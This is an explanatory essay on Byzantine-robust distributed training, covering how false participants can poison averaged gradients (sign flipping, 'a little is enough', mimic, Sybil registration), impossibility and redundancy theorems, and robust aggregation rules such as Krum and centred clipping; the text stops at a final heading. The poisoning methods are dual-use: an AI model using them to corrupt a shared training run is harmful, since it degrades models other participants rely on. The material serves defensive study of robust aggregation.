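# Robust distributed training without assumptions about data or network: what can be proved

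## How does distributed training work, and how can one participant spoil it?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on several computers at once, each working on its own share of the data. Some groups train this way because a single machine would take too long, and others because their data must stay where they are, as with patient records in hospitals. Robust distributed training aims to give the correctly working computers a good model even when others send wrong results, through a fault or on purpose.

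Until recently, organisers of large training runs over the internet admitted only participants they had approved. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with at least eight data-centre graphics processors could join or leave. The run trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller open run, in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

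### A training round

A model is a long list of numbers, called its parameters and written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step downhill by replacing θ with θ − γ × gradient, where γ is the learning rate. In practice, each gradient usually comes from a small random sample of the data, so it is noisy.

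*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) describes a round of training with a server. The server sends the current parameters to all n participants. Each participant computes the gradient of its own loss on its own data and sends it back. The server combines the n gradients into one with an aggregation rule, normally the mean, and takes a step. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, using the mean gives the same step that one big machine would take on the average of all the losses.

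Operators often save bandwidth by having participants take many training steps between exchanges. In the Covenant run, each participant took 30 steps alone, then sent the difference between its starting model and its updated model, compressed more than 146-fold. The aggregation combines these differences as it would combine gradients.

Without a server, every participant keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges messages with a few neighbours. In *Communication Compression for Decentralized Training* (2018), a participant computes a gradient on its local data, replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, and then applies the gradient. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022), the gradient step comes before the exchange. In the peer scheme of *Garfield* (2020), the machines exchange gradients but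 not models. When models travel only between neighbours, a change takes more rounds to reach participants farther away. On a chain of ten participants, a change at one end needs nine rounds to reach the other.

### One false update is enough

Suppose ten participants are training a model with a single parameter, currently 5. Nine honest participants send the gradient 1. The tenth wants the mean to be −100, so it sends −1,009, which brings the sum to −1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves the parameter to 15, whereas it would have moved to 4.9 if all ten had sent 1.

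The false participant can use the same arithmetic to make the mean equal any target U, by sending n × U minus the sum of the other updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for gradients of any length and for any weighted sum with no zero weights. Adding honest participants does not help, because the false participant only has to send a larger number. It can also get close to the target without knowing the other updates exactly. If it had guessed that the nine honest participants would each send 0.8, it would have sent −1,007.2, and the mean would have been −99.82.

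Averaging between peers has the same weakness. Suppose an honest participant averages its own model with those of three neighbours, giving each a weight of ¼, and three of the four values are 5. If the fourth comes from a dishonest neighbour that sends −415, the average becomes −100. The dishonest neighbour can also send different values to different honest participants.

One remedy is to limit the size of each update. Lidin and colleagues did this by scaling contributions relative to their median norm, so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large update. This stops the −1,009 update, but participants can still send updates in the wrong direction. If three of ten participants send −1 while the seven honest ones send 1, the mean falls from 1 to 0.4, and if five send −1, it falls to zero. Lidin and colleagues therefore added a validator, a program that tests on small batches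 of data whether a contribution lowers the loss. Most of the theory instead replaces the mean with a rule whose result outliers cannot shift arbitrarily far.

### The Byzantine participant

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, a term that comes from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and co-authors on agreement among unreliable computers. At most f of the n participants are Byzantine, and nobody knows which. They can collude, and Blanchard and colleagues also assume that they know the aggregation rule and every honest update. But the model used by He and colleagues, for instance, does not let them alter an honest machine's memory or tamper with messages between two honest neighbours.

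A faulty machine is assumed to be able to send any message, because a defence that withstands every possible message works whatever caused the fault. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing defences, lists hardware and software failures, corrupted local data and malice as causes. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) adds that the trusted part of a system often cannot predict what faulty machines will do, so any narrower assumption would be a guess. However, a worst-case bound can greatly overstate the harm from an ordinary bug or a faulty memory chip.

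Experiments cannot try every message, so they use a handful of standard attacks. Four of them recur:

- Sign flipping: the Byzantine participants send a gradient that points the opposite way to the honest one.
- "A little is enough": they add a small error, always in a harmful direction, that hides within the normal spread of honest updates.
- "Fall of empires", or inner product manipulation: they try to turn the combined update against the true gradient.
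- Mimic: they all copy one honest participant, whose data then count several times over.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the attacks "a little is enough" and "fall of empires" as biases too small to detect in any single round, which accumulate until training fails. The paper also introduces mimic, an attack in which the Byzantine participants all copy one honest participant's update. In its test with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, the copied update counted six times, and a filter had no grounds to reject it because it was genuine.

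Withstanding a list of attacks proves less than a theorem does. González and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, a rule that discards extreme values before averaging, with ten honest and two Byzantine participants on very uneven data. It did well against a tuned version of the "a little is enough" attack but poorly against the other two attacks. Their library therefore sensibly reports the accuracy under the most damaging attack in the user's list, but an attack missing from the list may do more damage.

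### Honest participants also disagree

Heterogeneity is how much honest participants' data, and therefore their gradients, differ. For example, ten participants might train a model to read handwritten digits, each with images of only one digit. The participant with the 3s computes a gradient that pushes the model towards answering "3" to everything, and the participant with the 7s pushes it towards "7", although both are honest. Even at the best common model, the individual gradients need not be zero, and they cancel only when all ten are added together.

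*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports this experiment without any attackers. When each participant had data from only one class, test accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on handwritten digits, 51 on small colour photographs and 55 on spoken keywords, compared with ordinary training on shuffled data. With two classes per participant, the largest falls were about 2, 16 and 15 points. *A study on performance limitations in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a much smaller test with a very simple network, which reached 73% accuracy with one class per participant and 80% with evenly mixed data.

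Part of that damage comes from the schedule, because in both experiments participants trained alone for at least one full pass over their data before averaging, and their models drifted apart. If participants send a gradient in every round, heterogeneity barely affects the mean, but it does weaken the defences. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest participants and no attackers. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy whether or not the participants' data were alike. Taking the median of each coordinate instead gave 97.7% with similar data and 80.4% with dissimilar data.

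A toy example illustrates their explanation. Suppose 51 participants send −1 and 50 send +1. The mean is about −0.01, so the model should barely move, but the median is −1. Rules that look for a typical participant, as the median does, go wrong when no participant is typical. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) still lists heterogeneity first among the obstacles to robust aggregation, because honest updates diverge and the rule cannot easily tell them from malicious ones. Sampling noise has a similar effect. Larger batches reduce that noise, but not the differences that arise when one participant's data contains only 3s.

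### What a convergence guarantee contains

The usual goal is to minimize the average honest loss Q(θ), which is the mean of the honest participants' loss functions and has lowest value Q*. Q leaves out the Byzantine participants' losses because the honest participants may never learn anything true about them. Reaching Q* exactly is generally impossible unless the honest participants' data are similar in some way.

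For some losses, one can prove that training approaches a minimum, meaning that Q(θ) − Q* becomes small. For neural networks, proofs usually aim to show only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero or nearly zero. A stationary point may be a global minimum, but it may also be a local minimum or a saddle point. For example, the function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where its gradient is zero, but it decreases without bound as y moves away from zero with x fixed.

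Three conditions on the loss appear again and again.

Smoothness means that the slope cannot change abruptly. For some constant L and any two parameter lists θ and θ′,

‖∇Q(θ′) − ∇Q(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖,

where ∇Q is the gradient and ‖·‖ is ordinary length. Without such a bound, even a short step could overshoot badly.

Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as a fixed parabola, in every direction. For some μ > 0,

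Q(θ′) ≥ Q(θ) + ⟨∇Q(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Such a loss has exactly one minimum and no other stationary point.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, PL for short, asks only that the slope be steep wherever the loss is far above its lowest value:

2μ(Q(θ) − Q*) ≤ ‖∇Q(θ)‖².

Strong convexity implies PL, but some losses satisfy PL without being strongly convex. For a model with two parameters, the loss θ₁²/2 satisfies PL with μ = 1 but is not strongly convex, because it is flat along θ₂. Under PL every stationary point is a global minimum, because the inequality forces the loss to equal its minimum wherever the gradient is zero.

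A theorem by Allouah and colleagues shows how the pieces fit together. After T rounds of gradient descent with a server,

Q(θ_T) − Q* ≤ κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)) + e^(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)T) × (Q(θ₀) − Q*).

Here κ bounds the aggregation rule's squared error as a multiple of the variance among honest gradients, so a smaller κ means a better rule. G and B limit heterogeneity by capping this variance at G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖². The gap on the left shrinks at the rate given by the exponential. The term without T is the error floor, which remains however long training runs. The result requires that Q is smooth and satisfies PL, the heterogeneity bound holds at every θ, fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, κB² is below 1 and the learning rate is 1/L.

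An example with invented numbers shows the floor. Let L = 10, μ = 1, κ = 0.25, G² = 4, B² = 1 and the initial gap be 100. The bound is about 3.0 after 50 rounds, 0.72 after 100 and 0.67 after 1,000, and more rounds do not lower it further. With no Byzantine participants and a plain mean, κ is zero and the bound is below 0.005 after 100 rounds.

If Q is smooth but doesn't satisfy PL, the same paper bounds only the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the rounds. The floor becomes κG²/(1 − κB²), and the rest of the bound shrinks like 1/T, much more slowly than an exponential. With the numbers above, the floor is 1.33 and the bound after 1,000 rounds is still 4.0. Because the bound applies to an average, it doesn't guarantee that the last model is a good one.

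### Four things a defence may assume

Every guarantee here requires some limit on the number of attackers. With f Byzantine participants out of n, Allouah and colleagues need f < n/2. The aggregation rule of Blanchard and colleagues needs 2f + 2 < n, which allows eight Byzantine participants out of 20. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same participants are Byzantine for the whole run, while *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) limits the number of faulty machines in each iteration. In peer-to-peer training, one well-connected attacker can do more harm than many at the edge of the network, so He and colleagues instead count the averaging weight that honest participants give to Byzantine neighbours.

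Assumptions about the data range from strict to loose. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest gradients come from the same distribution. Most later theorems allow differences up to a bound, such as the G and B above.

Assumptions about the network concern who can reach whom. Blanchard and colleagues openly assume a server that everybody can reach and trusts, which is already a strong assumption. For training without a server, He and colleagues require that the honest participants remain connected to each other after the Byzantine participants and their links are removed. Otherwise, two groups of honest participants have no reliable way to exchange information.

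The last kind concerns when messages arrive and who sends them. Most proofs suppose synchronous rounds, in which everyone's message arrives before the next step, and Blanchard and colleagues count a silent participant's update as zero. *Asynchronous Decentralized Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) removes the common clock so that slow machines don't hold up fast ones. In a hostile setting, however, an honest machine on a slow connection then looks the same as a Byzantine one that sends nothing. Identity matters because f is a count of participants. In a Sybil attack, one person registers many fake participants, and a theorem that tolerates 100 Byzantine participants out of 330 gives an operator no protection if a single attacker can register 400 times. Digital signatures show which registered participant sent a message, but they do not stop anyone from registering more than once.

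When researchers in this field claim to make no assumptions, they usually mean about the data or the network. They tend to still assume a limit on attackers, a common clock and trustworthy identities. Even a claim about the network alone can have conditions. He and colleagues present their method as one for arbitrary communication graphs, but their theorems require connected honest participants, synchronous rounds, bounded heterogeneity and a limit on Byzantine weight that tightens as the network gets sparser.

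## What can be guaranteed if nothing is assumed about the data?

Very little can be guaranteed if nothing is assumed about the data. Even a server with unlimited computing power may be unable to get near the best model for the honest participants, because several different sets of participants could be the honest ones.

The obstacle is lack of information, as can be seen in a setting that favors the server. Each participant sends a complete description of its loss function instead of one gradient per round. Honest participants send the true function, and a Byzantine participant must commit to a single false one. Anything impossible in this setting is also impossible when the server receives only gradients and those from a Byzantine participant need not match a single function across rounds.

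### Identical reports, different right answers

Suppose three participants train a model with one parameter x, and at most one of them is Byzantine. They report the losses (x − a)²/2 with a = 0, 0 and 10. If the third participant is lying, the honest losses are the first two, and the best model is x = 0. If the first is lying, the honest losses are the second and third, and the best model is x = 5. The server receives the same three functions in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Every answer is at least 2.5 away from either 0 or 5. So in one of the two cases, the average honest loss is at least 2.5²/2 = 3.125 above its minimum.

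Picking x at random does not help the server. The expected distances from x to 0 and from x to 5 still add up to at least 5, so one of them is at least 2.5.

If the 10 is replaced by an arbitrary number D, the two right answers become 0 and D/2, the unavoidable error becomes D/4, and the unavoidable excess loss becomes D²/32. For D = 1,000, the error is 250 and the excess loss is 31,250. Without a limit on how far honest participants may differ, D can be arbitrarily large, so no finite error bound covers every case.

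Some rules are still much better than others. The answer D/4 has the smallest worst-case error for these reports, but a server that always gave it would be easy to exploit. If the third participant is the liar, it can move the model arbitrarily far by choosing a large D, even though the two honest participants agree perfectly. The median of the three minima is 0, which is correct in that case. If the first participant is the liar, the median is off by D/2, but D is then a real difference between two honest participants. The median's error grows only with disagreement among honest participants, which is why much of the later theory bounds that disagreement, for instance through the G and B of the previous section.

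*Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) proves that no algorithm can always find the exact honest optimum if even one participant may be Byzantine. In its example, the first participant has the loss (x + 1)², the last has (x − 1)², and everyone in between has x² plus a constant. If the last participant is Byzantine, the honest minima lie between −1 and 0, so the output must too. If the first is Byzantine, the output must lie between 0 and 1. The participants in the middle cannot distinguish the two cases, so they must output 0, which is not the honest optimum in either case. Still, 0 can be nearly optimal. With 1,000 participants, the true optima are −1/999 and 1/999. The size of the error depends on how many participants are Byzantine and how far apart the honest losses lie.

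### Half the participants is too many

Suppose ten participants report losses, five with a minimum at 0 and five with a minimum at D, and five of the participants may be Byzantine. Either group could be the honest one, and any answer is at least D/2 from one of the two minima. The attackers choose D, so they can make the worst-case error as large as they like.

The honest participants in this example have identical losses, so even the strongest assumption that honest data are similar would not help the server. It would need outside information, such as trusted data of its own. The argument also applies when f > n/2, because two groups of n − f participants could each be the honest group, with the participants outside both groups Byzantine in either case. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) state in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that with f ≥ n/2 no deterministic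 algorithm can guarantee an output within any fixed distance of the honest optimum.

Without a server, the limit is stricter. Su and Vaidya assume n > 3f even when every participant is directly linked to every other, because a Byzantine participant can send different messages to others. If the channel ensures that everyone receives the same message, n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough for their results.

### When exact recovery is possible

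If at most f of the n participants are Byzantine, and f is less than n/2, the server can find the exact honest optimum when the honest losses overlap enough. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) identified the overlap needed, which they call 2f-redundancy. It requires every group of at least n − 2f honest participants to have exactly the same minimisers as all the honest participants together. The threshold is n − 2f because the server can count on only n − f truthful reports, and if it finds n − f reports that are consistent with each other, up to f of them may still be false, leaving as few as n − 2f truthful ones.

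For convex and differentiable losses, exact recovery is possible if and only if 2f-redundancy holds. This has been proved under the assumptions that f is below n/2 and that the total loss of every group has a finite minimum.

Linear regression without noise is a good test case. Suppose five participants want to find two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, whose true values are 2 and 1. Each participant holds one exact equation, and its loss is the squared error in that equation. One participant may be Byzantine, so any three honest participants must be able to determine the answer by themselves. Let the true equations be:

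- Participants 1, 2 and 3: θ₁ = 2
- Participant 4: θ₂ = 1
- Participant 5: θ₁ + θ₂ = 3

The pair (2, 1) satisfies all five, so everyone shares a minimiser. Suppose participant 5 lies and reports θ₁ + θ₂ = 7. Participants 1 to 4 then agree on (2, 1), while participants 1, 2, 3 and 5 agree on (2, 5), and the server cannot tell whether participant 4 or participant 5 is lying. By changing the 7, participant 5 can move the false solution as far away as it wants. Sharing one minimiser does not prevent this, because the first three participants also share every other pair with θ₁ = 2.

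If participant 3 instead holds the equation θ₁ − θ₂ = 1, any three participants hold at least two independent equations, which determine both numbers. If participant 5 again reports 7, the only four reports consistent with one another are those of participants 1 to 4, so the server recovers (2, 1).

Gupta and Vaidya point out that similar conditions were already known in other fields. Engineers can reconstruct a system's state despite f faulty sensors exactly when any n − 2f correct sensors determine it. An error-correcting code can repair f wrong symbols exactly when any two of its codewords differ in at least 2f + 1 places.

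#### Why redundancy is sufficient

The server looks for a point x and a group of n − f reports such that x minimises the total loss of every subgroup of n − 2f reports. The honest optimum meets this condition for any group of n − f honest participants, so the search always succeeds.

Any x the algorithm finds comes from a group with at most f Byzantine members and therefore at least n − 2f honest ones, and x minimises the total loss of those honest members. By redundancy, x also minimises the total loss of all honest participants. This half of the proof does not need convex or differentiable losses. However, the algorithm needs a lot of computation. With 20 participants, five of them Byzantine, there are 15,504 groups of 15, each with 3,003 subgroups of ten.

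#### Why redundancy is necessary

Suppose an algorithm always recovers the honest optimum. It cannot distinguish a run in which everyone is honest from one in which participant i is Byzantine but sends the same report, so its output x must minimise both the total of all n losses and the total without participant i's loss. Both totals have zero gradient at x, so their difference, the loss that participant i reported, does too. Since that loss is convex, x minimises it. The same argument applies to every i, so all the reported losses share a minimiser.

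The first version of the regression example got this far and still failed, so the proof needs a second step. Take n − f honest participants, and suppose that n − 2f of them share an extra minimiser z that is not optimal for the whole n − f. In the example, participants 1, 2 and 3 shared the extra point (2, 5). Let the f participants outside the n − f report losses with a single minimum at z. The server now faces two possibilities:

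- These f participants are lying, and z is a wrong answer.
- The f participants left over from the honest group are lying, and z is the only right answer.

The reports are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that correctly returns z in the second case also returns z in the first, where z is wrong. An always-correct algorithm can therefore exist only if there is no such z, which is what 2f-redundancy requires.

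The necessity proof assumes that Byzantine participants can report any convex, differentiable loss and still appear honest. If the server knew more about the shape of honest losses, it could rule out some of those reports and might need less redundancy.

### How far real data fall short

Redundancy holds when all participants' data come from the same distribution and each participant's loss is the expected loss over that distribution. Real participants have finite samples, which differ by chance even if the distribution is the same. Liu and colleagues add that the distributions are rarely the same, and they call exact recovery in practical distributed learning extremely difficult, if not impossible.

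A very large model does not automatically solve this. The ten participants from the previous section, each with images of a single digit, share a minimiser if the network is big enough to bring all ten losses to zero at once. But with one possible Byzantine participant, redundancy also requires that any eight of them determine the best models. Without the participants who hold the 3s and the 7s, many models fit the other eight participants' data perfectly but misclassify both missing digits, so the condition fails as it did in the regression example.

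### Approximate redundancy

Liu and colleagues therefore relaxed the condition to (2f, ε)-redundancy, which allows the minimisers to move by up to ε when participants drop out. More exactly, for any group of n − f participants and any subgroup of at least n − 2f, every minimiser of either must lie within ε of a minimiser of the other. With ε = 0, this is ordinary 2f-redundancy.

An algorithm's output should now lie within some distance of a minimiser for each group of n − f honest participants. The definition uses groups of n − f because the server cannot tell whether there are f attackers or fewer. The distance is between parameters because multiplying all the losses by 1,000 would change any tolerance expressed in units of loss but not the minimisers.

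By the first theorem, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a distance of ε unless (2f, ε)-redundancy holds. The three-participant example shows why. Suppose the two honest participants have minima at 0 and 10, so the best common model is 5. Each honest minimum is 5 away from that model, so redundancy requires ε to be at least 5. The Byzantine participant reported a minimum at 0 earlier, but it does more harm by reporting −10. The server then receives 0, 10 and −10. If the participant reporting −10 is lying, the right answer is 5, and if the participant reporting 10 is lying, it is −5. Any output is at least 5 away from the right answer in one of these cases, which is twice the unavoidable error in the first example.

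The general proof uses the same mirror trick. Suppose a group S of n − f participants and one of its subgroups have minimisers more than ε apart. Participants outside S can report losses that, combined with the subgroup's losses, move the minimiser equally far from the subgroup's in the opposite direction. The subgroup and these outsiders together also have n − f members, so either they or S could be the honest group. The minimisers of these two groups are more than 2ε apart, so no output can be within ε of both.

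The second theorem is positive but weaker. If (2f, ε)-redundancy holds, an algorithm can guarantee a distance of at most 2ε. For each group of n − f reports, the server finds a minimiser and measures its distance from the minimisers of every subgroup of n − 2f reports. It then outputs the minimiser whose largest such distance is smallest.

For any honest group this largest distance is at most ε, so it is also at most ε for the chosen group. The chosen group and the honest group share at least n − 2f members. The output is within ε of a minimiser for these shared members, and that minimiser is within ε of one for the whole honest group. The output is therefore within 2ε of a minimiser for the whole honest group.

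The two theorems leave a factor of two between what is necessary and what this algorithm achieves, and the algorithm can lose that factor. Suppose the reports are at 0, 10 and −10. The pairs (0, 10) and (0, −10) have their minima at 5 and −5, each 5 away from the minima of the pair's two members. The pair (10, −10) has its minimum at 0, which is 10 away from each member's minimum. The server therefore picks 5 or −5, and if it picks the wrong one, it is 10 off. If it had answered 0, it would have been 5 off in either case.

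### Practical algorithms need more than redundancy

Searching all groups is infeasible for large n. Faster algorithms exist, but they require extra conditions on the losses and tolerate far fewer attackers.

Liu and colleagues analysed gradient descent in which the server discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. They assume that each honest loss is smooth with constant L, that the average loss of any n − f honest participants is strongly convex with constant μ, and that the learning rate shrinks suitably. They also require α = 1 − (f/n)(1 + 2L/μ) to be positive. The model then ends up within 4Lf/(αμ) × ε of the honest optimum. With 20 participants, one of them Byzantine, and L/μ = 2, this bound is about 10.7ε. With L/μ = 10, α is negative, so the theorem does not cover even one Byzantine participant among 20.

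For training without a server, Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, proposed a method for networks in which everyone can reach everyone. Each participant ignores the f received models that are farthest from its own, moves towards the others, and then returns to the nearest minimiser of its own loss. Under exact redundancy, smoothness and strong convexity, all honest participants converge to the honest optimum if

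f/(n − f) < (1 − √(1 + μ/L))².

Since μ cannot exceed L here, the right-hand side is at most about 0.17, so fewer than 15% of the participants may be Byzantine. For μ/L = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.0024, and tolerating one Byzantine participant requires at least 421 participants in total. These conditions are sufficient, and the methods may work beyond them, but the proofs do not cover Byzantine fractions close to one half.

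### Optimal without attackers or resilient with them

*Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proved that if honest losses may be any convex functions of one parameter with bounded slopes, no algorithm can both always find the optimum of the average loss when nobody attacks and limit the damage when somebody does. If an algorithm always finds that optimum when there are no attackers, a single Byzantine participant can steer it to any value and remain undetected.

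The attacker chooses a target, adds up the slopes of all the other losses there, and picks a convex function whose slope at the target cancels that sum. It then follows the algorithm faithfully with this function as its loss. The total slope at the target is zero, so the target minimises the sum of the participants' apparent losses. An honest participant could have had the same function, so the algorithm cannot detect the attack and must return the target.

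For example, let nine honest participants each have a loss that is smallest at 0 and has a slope of 1 beyond x = 1. The attacker wants the answer 100, so it claims that its loss is 10|x − 100|. Between 1 and 100 the total slope is 9 − 10 = −1, and beyond 100 it is 9 + 10 = 19. The total loss has its only minimum at 100.

Sundaram and Gharesifard also showed that, in ordinary peer-to-peer optimisation with shrinking steps, an attacker whose messages can reach everyone determines the result by never changing its value, because the others all drift towards it. Running the algorithm correctly on an invented loss is a worse attack, because a monitor might notice a value that never changes but would have no reason to suspect a participant that follows the algorithm.

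The theorem depends on how broad a class of losses the algorithm must accept. In the example, the attacker's loss was ten times as steep as anyone else's. If everybody knew that no honest slope exceeds 1, the attacker could not outweigh nine participants whose losses all slope the other way. Some narrow classes of loss avoid the conflict. If each of eleven participants has a loss of the form |x − a|, the median of the eleven values of a is exactly optimal when nobody attacks, and one liar can move it no farther than a neighbouring honest value.

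For richer losses, algorithms can offer only weaker guarantees. The redundancy-based algorithms don't guarantee optimality when honest losses lack redundancy. Sundaram and Gharesifard's own method discards extreme values and, on suitable networks, guarantees only that the honest participants end up somewhere in the range of their individual optima. The median's drop in accuracy on dissimilar digit data, with no attackers present, gives an idea of how much can be lost.

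### What survives without redundancy

Gupta and Vaidya found a guarantee, which they call weak resilience, that needs no similarity between honest participants. It requires only that losses are never negative, which is true of most losses in machine learning, such as squared error. Under this guarantee, the server finds a model whose total loss over all but at most f honest participants is no larger than the lowest total loss any model could reach over all honest participants.

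Again the server collects complete loss functions. For every group of n − f participants it computes the lowest possible total loss, and it outputs the minimiser for the group whose total is lowest. That total cannot exceed the lowest possible total for any n − f honest participants, which cannot exceed the lowest possible total for all the honest participants. Removing the Byzantine members from the chosen group cannot increase its total, because no reported loss is negative. At most f honest participants are missing from the group. The proof works for f below n/2 and does not require convex losses.

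Given the reports 0, 0 and 10, the method chooses the first two participants and outputs x = 0. If the first participant was lying, the honest participants are the second and third, and their lowest possible total loss is 25. At x = 0 the second participant's loss is 0, which is below 25, so the guarantee holds. The third participant's loss is 50, or D²/2 if its report is D instead of 10. Weak resilience does not limit the loss of the honest participants it leaves out. With ten participants, three of them Byzantine, it limits the loss of only four of the seven honest ones.

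If the server first subtracts from each loss its own minimum, the same algorithm recovers the exact optimum whenever 2f-redundancy holds. Under redundancy, the honest participants share a model at which all their shifted losses are zero, so the chosen group's total must also be zero. The group's honest members, of whom there are at least n − 2f, then all have zero loss at the output. By redundancy, a model that minimizes their total loss also minimizes the total loss of all honest participants. The operator does not have to know in advance whether the data are redundant. But the algorithm still searches through all groups, so it is more a proof of what is possible than a practical tool.

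Su and Vaidya asked instead how many honest participants can influence the answer at all. They let the algorithm minimise any weighted average of the honest losses, not just the plain average, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and they sought as many positive weights as possible. They proved that, with h honest participants, no algorithm can guarantee positive weights for more than h − f of them.

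An example with four participants, one of them Byzantine, proves that an honest participant can have no influence on the result. Let their losses be squared distances from 1, 2, 2 and 4. If the fourth is lying, the honest minima lie between 1 and 2, so the output must too. If the first is lying, the output must lie between 2 and 4. The second and third participants cannot distinguish the two cases, so the output must be 2. Suppose the fourth was in fact lying. At x = 2 the second and third losses have zero slope, but the first has a positive slope, so the weighted slopes can add up to zero only if the first participant's weight is zero, even though it was honest.

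Su and Vaidya also showed that this limit can be reached when the model has one parameter, every participant can reach every other, and n > 3f. All participants broadcast their full loss functions. At each x, the algorithm drops the f largest positive slopes and the f most negative ones, and outputs a point at which the remaining slopes add up to zero. In the example, the slopes at x = 2 are 2, 0, 0 and −4. Dropping the 2 and the −4 leaves two zeros, so the output is 2. With ten participants, three of them Byzantine, at least four of the seven honest ones receive a weight of at least 1/8. In 2021 Liu and colleagues knew of no comparable result for general losses with more than one parameter.

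In these constructions, the honest participants who lose their influence are those whose data differ most from the rest. A robust method is therefore most likely to ignore a hospital with unusual patients, and the server cannot give that hospital's data full weight without giving the same weight to an attacker who makes up similar data.

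## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee for arbitrary inputs?

In every round, a robust aggregation rule estimates the mean of the honest vectors from n vectors, up to f of which may be false. Suppose four honest participants send the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a Byzantine one sends 100. The honest mean is 2.5, but the mean of all five numbers is 22. The standard rules limit the effect of the 100 in different ways. They also differ in how much computation they need, which depends on n and on the dimension d, the number of entries in each vector (one per model parameter).

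### Rules that treat each coordinate separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the first entries of the n vectors, then the median of their second entries, and so on. For the five numbers above it gives 3. Computing it takes time proportional to dn, as with the plain mean.

The trimmed mean sorts the n values in each coordinate, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, it discards 1 and 100 and averages 2, 3 and 4, which also gives 3. Sorting raises the running time to dn log n. A false value can survive the trimming only if it lies between two honest values, so attackers cannot push any coordinate outside the honest range.

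A rule that aggregates each coordinate separately can produce a vector unlike any the participants sent. Suppose three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each one's data concern a different parameter. The mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 are both (0, 0, 0). The model would stop changing, although every participant's loss could still fall.

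### Rules that compare whole vectors

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, so it is again 3. For the three vectors above, however, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

The geometric median has no general formula, so servers approximate it. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the vectors. Each vector's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to prevent division by zero. For the five numbers, starting from the mean of 22, the estimate moves to 8.3, then 4.2, then 3.8. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) stopped after three such steps, which in this example would leave the estimate at 3.8 when the median is 3. Each step takes about dn operations.

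Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, outputs one of the vectors it receives. It scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the vector with the lowest score. With the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, each score covers two neighbours. The score is 2 for both 2 and 3, 5 for both 1 and 4, and 18,625 for 100, so Krum outputs 2 or 3. The server has to compute the distance between every pair of vectors, which takes on the order of dn² operations.

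Blanchard and colleagues explain that Krum's score leaves out distant vectors because counting them would let Byzantine participants get a false vector chosen. Suppose five honest participants send −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two Byzantine ones send 600 and 100. The mean of all seven is 100, and the mean has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the points, so a rule that counted every distance would choose the false 100. Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours, which gives 0 a score of 6 and 100 a score of 29,405.

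Since Krum outputs a single participant's vector, it keeps all of that participant's sampling noise. Multi-Krum reduces the noise by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which Multi-Krum was more robust and trained faster than Krum.

### Centred clipping

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced centred clipping, which starts from a guess v and limits how far any one vector can pull it. One step replaces v with

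v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the received vectors and τ is the clipping radius. A vector within distance τ of v pulls with its full offset. A vector farther away pulls in its own direction, but only with length τ. Each step costs dn, and because each participant's term depends only on v and its own vector, the rule works with secure aggregation, in which the server sees only the sum of the contributions.

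With the five numbers, a starting guess of 0 and τ = 5, the first step gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3. The next two steps give 3.6 and 3.72, and the values converge to 3.75. The 100 contributes 5 to the sum in every step, and the four honest numbers offset this only when v is 1.25 above their mean.

The result depends on the radius τ. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes τ as moving the rule between the mean and the geometric median. In the example, clipping until convergence gives 3 with τ = 1 and 22 with a huge τ. But *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that for a fixed number of steps, a tiny radius just returns the starting guess. The starting guess matters less if the server runs many steps. The original paper proves that one step is enough when the server starts from a good guess, such as the previous round's result.

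### A guarantee for every set of inputs

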